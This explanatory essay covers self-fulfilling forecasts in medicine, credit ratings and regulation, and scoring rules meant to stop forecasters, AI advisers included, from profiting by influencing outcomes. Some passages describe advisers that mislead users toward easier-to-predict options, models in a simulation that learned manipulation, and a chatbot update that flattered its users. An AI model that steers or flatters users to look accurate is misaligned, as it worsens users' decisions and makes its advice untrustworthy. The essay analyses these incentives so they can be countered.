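In medicine, a harmful forecast can look more accurate after doctors start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

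Suppose 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive six months with treatment. Without it, survival stays at 70% for slow tumours but falls to 30% for fast ones. Hospitals often judge such a model by its discrimination, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. If the two groups are the same size, discrimination is 0.60 with treatment and 0.70 without it, so the model seems to have improved because more of the patients with poor forecasts are dying.

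Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal the problem at first, since the model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which 30% survive. If the hospital then retrains the model on its new records, it will correctly predict 30%, much like the agency whose harsh rating proved accurate.

Medical forecasts can also be self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital, so that staff can prevent it. Preventing those readmissions makes the predictions look wrong, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy might drop a useful model.

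van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that harmful models can keep or improve their discrimination, and their simulations produced such cases without extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, so their work shows that hospitals could fall into this trap but not how often they do. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients fare.

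### A test for a general-purpose adviser

A similar trial could test whether a chatbot changes the outcomes it forecasts. Crowdfunding would suit it because a campaign succeeds if enough people back it, and the result is public within weeks. The chatbot would first privately forecast whether each of several thousand campaigns will reach its target. It would then show users its forecasts for a randomly chosen half of the campaigns. Users who asked about the other half would get the same facts without a forecast, and nobody would receive a false forecast.

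Researchers would compare campaigns with similar forecasts, some shown to users and some hidden. If the forecasts are self-fulfilling, showing them should raise the success rate of campaigns with good forecasts and lower it for those with poor ones. Suppose these groups would otherwise succeed 70% and 30% of the time. The trial would need about 1,300 campaigns with shown forecasts and 1,300 with hidden ones in each group, or a little over 5,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in each group. Researchers could also use the hidden forecasts to measure how accurate the adviser is without its own influence.

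The trial has to randomise campaigns, not users, because everyone who backs a campaign shares its outcome. Backers might also move money from campaigns with hidden forecasts to those with good published forecasts, which would exaggerate the effect. To check for this, the researchers could hide every forecast in some product categories and see whether campaigns there did better than campaigns with hidden forecasts in other categories. They could then repeat the trial with several advisers showing the same forecast, to measure how much their agreement adds to the effect.

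## Which rules and payment schemes have weakened these feedbacks?

The best-measured improvement in credit ratings came when investors began paying a second agency to rate the same companies. Laws that punish forecasters for mistakes have had more mixed results, partly because they usually punish only forecasts that were too optimistic. Most reforms aimed to reduce bias, so studies provide much more evidence on whether forecasts became more accurate than on whether they influenced outcomes less. Research on scoring rules addresses influence directly, but researchers have so far tested the rules only in simulations.

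### Who pays

Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging issuers. The American agency Egan-Jones revived the older arrangement by charging investors, and it began rating different companies at different times. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started covering it. According to the CFA Institute's digest (2014), the study covered 588 companies between 1999 and 2011 and found that S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones's coverage began. Markets also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades.

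Fitch's growth seems to have had the opposite effect on S&P, so the arrival of a competitor can't be the whole explanation. Xia attributes S&P's response to Egan-Jones to concern for its reputation, since a generous S&P rating was easier to spot once investors could see a second rating that the issuer hadn't paid for. S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own, which fits this explanation better than simple copying. But Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that investors were already watching more closely, which alone could have made S&P more careful. Xia ran three further tests of causation, but the evidence is still weaker than if the companies had been chosen at random.

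The second rating also changed how companies behaved. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where issuer-paid ratings tended to be inflated. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* finds that investors demanded higher yields when the issuer-paid rating was more favourable than the investor-paid one, and that some companies then borrowed from banks instead of issuing bonds. An inflated rating therefore lowered borrowing costs less when investors could compare it with another.

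Investors have their own reasons to want a biased rating, since those who own a bond gain from a high rating and those who have bet against it gain from a low one. Tang, Peytcheva and Li (2018), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, asked graduate business students to act as rating analysts and told them whether an important client owned the company's securities or had bet against them. The students raised or lowered their ratings to suit the client's position, but the bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to notice it.

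Something similar may happen in practice. Egan-Jones had told regulators that it didn't know its subscribers' positions, but the SEC found that the firm's employees knew some of them and, in at least three cases, had told Sean Egan, its founder and main analyst. The firm settled charges that included conflict-of-interest violations (SEC, 2013). The SEC (2022) later charged it again, alleging that sales considerations had influenced Egan's rating work for a client.

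Insurers have a particular incentive to favour generous ratings on high-yield bonds, because they want high yields but can hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Fazeli (2022), in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that among bonds rated by both Egan-Jones and Moody's, Egan-Jones was more favourable to those with higher yields. The pattern was stronger where a better rating could reduce the capital an insurer had to hold. Egan-Jones may have favoured these bonds because the market had overestimated their risk, but that wouldn't obviously explain why the capital thresholds made a difference.

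Investor-paid ratings seem no better overall than issuer-paid ones. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. So the gain that Xia measured probably came from having two agencies with different customers, and it might disappear if one payment system replaced the other.

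Such agencies also struggle to grow, and one reason, in a model by Bongaerts (*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, 2019), is that some investors benefit from the ratings without paying for them. Egan-Jones has meanwhile expanded in private credit. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the firm's roughly 25 analysts issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025, or about one per analyst every two working days. In China, where several top-rated companies have defaulted, agencies are trying out investor payment (Caixin Global, *In Depth*, 2025).

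For AI advisers, the counterpart is payment by users instead of advertisers. Subscriptions already provide much of the industry's income, and they remove the advertiser's interest in the answer. But users still want good news, as bondholders do. ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025, when OpenAI released the update that flattered its users. Showing users a second forecast, from an adviser with a different source of income, would more closely match what worked with ratings. American and European consumer law requires companies to make advertising recognisable, but has no rule on who should pay for advice.

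### How much force a forecast has

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis, required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The removal has been slow. The SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* lists removals in December 2013 and June 2023. The 2023 rule replaced ratings with a standard based on credit risk models. Lizarraga (2023), then a commissioner, described this standard as a way to limit evasion and manipulation. But these models are also forecasts, and if many firms use similar ones, the models' errors will still push those firms in the same direction.

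Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, studied how bond prices responded to downgrades between 2003 and 2014, taking a larger response as a sign that the rating contained more information. After the Act, downgrades of simple companies lowered prices by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points more than before the crisis. The response did not change significantly for complex companies, such as banks and firms with many lines of business.

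The improvement came mainly from bonds that insurers and mutual funds owned little of. Many of these insurers and funds still had to use ratings, so issuers could still sell them bonds with uninformative ratings. The comparison comes close to testing the link between influence and reward, because ratings lost some of their legal force. But on the same day, the Act also made rating agencies easier to sue, so it can't fully separate the effects of the two reforms.

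A larger price movement also means that the downgrade raised the company's borrowing costs more. Removing a rating's legal force may therefore make it more influential, if investors come to trust it more. Mollengarden makes a related legal objection. Congress deleted references to ratings from regulations because it worried that investors relied on them too much, but this doesn't stop investors from relying on them by choice.

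The European Union instead controls when agencies publish. Under the rule reproduced by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an agency must publish a calendar each December for the coming year. It may set at most three dates for rating a government that hasn't asked to be rated, and every date must be a Friday. ESMA (2023) explains that agencies must publish after EU markets close and at least an hour before they reopen, which gives investors the weekend to consider the rating. An agency may depart from the calendar if it explains why, as S&P did when it downgraded France in October 2025, weeks before its scheduled review. Britain has a similar rule, under which Scope Ratings' *Publication Calendar 2026* (2025) also lists only Fridays.

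Leaks gave regulators one reason to want a fixed calendar for rating announcements. Michaelides examined sovereign downgrades from 1988 to 2012 in *The adverse effects of systematic leakage ahead of official sovereign debt rating announcements* and found that share prices fell abnormally in the days before them, especially in countries with weaker institutions. The agencies had shown their decisions to government officials several days before announcing them. A calendar doesn't prevent this early disclosure, and traders can use it to work out when to listen for rumours.

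We don't know whether the calendar has softened the effect of downgrades. In *It's not time to make a change*, Fornari and Zaghini studied 68 euro-area downgrades between 2006 and 2018, whose dates investors usually knew in advance. The price of insurance against company defaults still rose by about 0.7% in the following week, enough to raise a $1,000 premium to $1,007. Most euro-area downgrades in that period came before or during 2013, the year of the new rule, and the researchers didn't compare downgrades under the old and new rules.

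An AI forecast has the most influence when it triggers a decision automatically. European data protection law already limits this by giving people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Oversight would have no effect if a loan officer approved whatever the system recommended, so its benefit depends on how often the officer disagrees. Fixed publication dates would suit an AI forecast that a company publishes to everyone, but not a chatbot that answers questions all day.

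### Penalties for being wrong

Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the SEC to punish them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from before the Act with those from the two years after it. The odds of a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. When a bond was downgraded, its price fell by an average of 0.65% after the Act, compared with 1.02% before, and the company's share price fell by an average of 1.25%, compared with 2.46% before.

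The reason may be that agencies are penalised mainly for ratings that are too generous. An investor may sue over an investment-grade bond that defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a speculative bond that doesn't. Suppose a default on an investment-grade bond costs the agency $10 million, and a needlessly harsh rating costs it $200,000 in annoyed clients. To minimise its expected losses, the agency should give a speculative rating to any bond with a default risk above about 2%. If the first penalty doubles, the threshold drops to about 1%, and bonds with a risk between 1% and 2% lose their investment grade although nothing about the borrowers has changed. If a harsh rating also makes default more likely, the law has pushed the agency towards the tough equilibrium in Manso's model.

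A "false warning" here means a speculative rating on a bond that doesn't default within a year. Most speculative bonds fit that definition, even when correctly rated, and so would the bonds of any company that avoided default because of the warning. The weaker price reactions are better evidence that ratings became less informative, but they conflict with Jankowitsch and colleagues' results. The choice of baseline may explain much of the conflict. Dimitrov and colleagues' earlier period includes the financial crisis, when Jankowitsch and colleagues found the strongest reactions, whereas the improvement for simple companies is measured against the calmer years before the crisis. However, Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions, and the effects they found were stronger where Fitch was weak and the older agencies had more reputation to protect.

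Results elsewhere also differ. *Regulating rating agencies* reports that Europe's reforms reduced inflated ratings of financial institutions but increased false warnings and unwarranted downgrades. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of American states rose and became more stable after the act, though the recovery from recession may have contributed.

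Liability can also make forecasters withdraw. Under another part of Dodd-Frank, rating agencies could be sued as experts if a bond's registration documents included their ratings. The agencies refused to let issuers include them, and Dimitrov and colleagues report that the market for asset-backed securities froze until the SEC suspended the rule for those products.

An AI company that faced penalties only for optimistic advice would have the same reasons to exaggerate risks or decline to answer. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, including AI. People can claim compensation under these rules for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money lost on a bad investment. The AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. That ban would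 be hard to apply to an honest forecast that comes true because people believe it.

### Separating research from sales

In 2003 ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their stock research had served their banking business. The settlement separated analysts from investment bankers, barred the banks from basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, and required them to publish their analysts' past recommendations and price targets.

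Ohad Kadan and co-authors studied the effects of this settlement and related rules in a 2009 paper. After the rules took effect, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no more likely than others to recommend its shares, although they were still reluctant to recommend selling them. Optimistic recommendations became less common and more informative, while neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative. Overall, recommendations became less informative, even though the rules had reduced the bias they targeted.

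Since 2000, fair-disclosure rules have barred American companies from giving important information to selected outsiders, which removed another reason for analysts to please managers. Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy found that analysts had made much better recommendations about companies whose senior managers had attended the same university as the analyst. The advantage was worth about 9% a year before the rules and almost nothing afterwards.

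Rating agencies were exempt from Regulation FD until Dodd-Frank removed the exemption, as *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017) explains. The agencies argued that they could still receive confidential information. Yet *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* found that share prices stopped reacting to rating changes, though bond prices still did. *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) reports that downgrades more often followed earnings announcements, which is consistent with agencies relying more on public information. Ratings therefore influenced shareholders less, partly because they contained less news.

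Europe went further in 2018 by making brokers charge fund managers separately for research and trading. Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota found that fewer analysts then covered each large company, that less accurate analysts were more likely to leave, and that the remaining forecasts were more accurate. This is rare evidence of a rule that helped more accurate forecasters stay in the market. Britain and the EU have since allowed combined payments again, partly out of concern about the supply of research.

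An AI company could similarly keep the staff who evaluate its adviser's answers independent of those responsible for growth and advertising. OpenAI's promise to let concerns about behaviour block a release is a small step in that direction. In the United States, the SEC proposed going much further in 2023. Its rule would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Registered investment advisers who use AI are still bound by older duties of loyalty, but these don't generally cover a chatbot that somebody asks about a pension. RealPage's agreement to stop using competitors' current data resembles a disclosure rule, because it limits the private information behind a recommendation.

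### Scores that don't reward influence

A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest forecast gets the best expected score. The guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the event. To see what goes wrong when it can, split the expected squared error into two parts, where *f* is the forecast and *p* is the event's probability after publication:

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part measures the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Normally the forecaster can change only the first. But for the borrower whose default risk is 5% plus half the published figure, forecasting 0% instead of the correct 10% adds just 0.0025 of inaccuracy and cuts the unpredictability from 0.09 to 0.0475. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors showed that the forecast with the best expected score generally isn't a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, they could design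 scoring rules that bring it as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes.

One solution is to score only the inaccuracy. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give formulas that estimate it from repeated cases. If an agency publishes 0% for a thousand similar borrowers and 50 default, its estimated inaccuracy is about 0.0025. If it publishes 10% and 100 default, its estimated inaccuracy is about zero, so the correct forecast scores better. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each situation. A consumer lender has these, but an agency that rates governments may not. The method also treats all fixed points alike. If an agency could accurately call a borrower either safe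 or risky, it would score equally well for both ratings, although far more borrowers fail when rated risky.

Another solution is to forecast what will happen under each possible action. Suppose officials impose social distancing only if a forecaster predicts many infections, and distancing keeps infections low. Any single forecast will be wrong, but "many without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues proved that this works in general only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the stated action, and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. The forecaster must also define the actions in enough detail. For example, a forecast of what happens if a lender raises the interest rate can still influence how far the lender raises it.

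Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to lie, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified in 2010. Suppose a shop owner will choose the plan with the best chance of success. Renovating has a 50% chance and opening a second branch has a 25% chance. If the adviser reports these chances honestly, the owner renovates and the adviser's expected squared error is 0.25. If the adviser instead puts renovation at 20%, the owner opens the branch, and the false forecast is never tested. The adviser's expected error falls to 0.19 because the branch's outcome is easier to predict.

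Paying the adviser for results would fix this. In Boeken and colleagues' version, the adviser earns a fee when the owner succeeds, plus a smaller bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be worth less than the difference between the best option and any other, or the adviser might recommend a worse option to earn it. This reverses Manso's arrangement, in which accuracy comes first and a small survival fee breaks ties. Boeken and colleagues' scheme assumes that the owner follows the forecasts, that both sides can measure success, and that they know roughly how much the options differ in value. They might be able to measure success by a shop's profit, but few people could write a formula for a good career.

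### Two advisers scored against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids having to measure what the user wants. Two or more advisers forecast the result of every option, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores always add up to zero. With two advisers and squared error, the first one's expected score is

(*f*₂ − *p*)² − (*f*₁ − *p*)².

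The unpredictability has cancelled out. Steering the owner towards an easier question helps both advisers equally, so neither gains.

The owner also needs a way to choose when the advisers disagree. In one of Hudson's schemes, the owner believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the best option. If both advisers give renovation a 20% chance, the owner opens the branch and both score zero. If one of them honestly said 50% instead, the owner would renovate and that adviser would win by 0.09. An adviser who oversells the branch by giving it a 60% chance gets the owner to open it, but loses by 0.12 to a rival who says 25%.

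Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the owner takes the best option and both advisers are honest about it. They have no reason to lie about the rejected options, though small errors about them may go unpunished. If the owner sometimes chooses at random among acceptable options, the advisers also have reason to be honest about those. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. Ordinary competition is therefore unlikely to produce it, since two advisers in a growing market can both gain by steering their customers.

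Winner-takes-all contests give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, which Hudson's rule also removes. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 90% but reports 95% loses to an honest rival by 0.0025 on average.

The rule's most doubtful assumption is that the advisers know the same things. Suppose both know that renovation has a 50% chance of success, but only the first knows that the branch has a 40% chance. The second thinks it is 20%. If the first adviser claims 51% for the branch, the owner opens it. The first adviser is off by 11 points and the second by 20, so the first wins by about 0.03. Honest forecasts would have led the owner to renovate, and the advisers would have tied. The better-informed adviser has therefore won by lowering the owner's chance of success from 50% to 40%. The rule also assumes that advisers care only about their scores. An adviser who earns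 commission on new branches would accept a slightly worse score to get one opened.

Hudson tested the zero-sum rule in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately rewarded influence. Accuracy and the user's results kept rising with the rule, whereas without it the models became more accurate about whichever action the user took but less accurate about the rest, and the user's results stopped improving early. In a second experiment, the rule also removed manipulation that models had already learned. When the two forecasts differed slightly, the rule removed it faster than training with no reward for influence. This suggests that the scheme can work despite small differences in information, but nobody has shown that it works on real decisions.

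Parts of the scheme already exist. Metaculus compares each participant's accuracy with that of the others, so its peer scores add up to zero. It also publishes rankings of AI models, which are the nearest thing AI advisers have to a track record. But its questions mostly concern public events rather than the results of a user's own choices. Dodd-Frank requires rating agencies to disclose how accurate their past ratings were. The AI Act requires accuracy figures for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, but there is no similar duty to publish how a general-purpose chatbot's forecasts turned out.

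Even a perfect track record doesn't show whether a forecaster predicted events or helped cause them. Telling the two apart requires withholding some forecasts at random, as in the crowdfunding trial, and comparing outcomes with and without them. AI companies could do this with the A/B tests they already run. But they use these tests mainly to see which version people prefer, and no developer of a general-purpose adviser is known to have published one that measures its effect on the events it forecasts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they create and to give approved researchers access to data, but it doesn't require them to withhold anything at random. Without that, researchers would have the same difficulty as those who study downgrades in telling whether a forecast affected the outcome.
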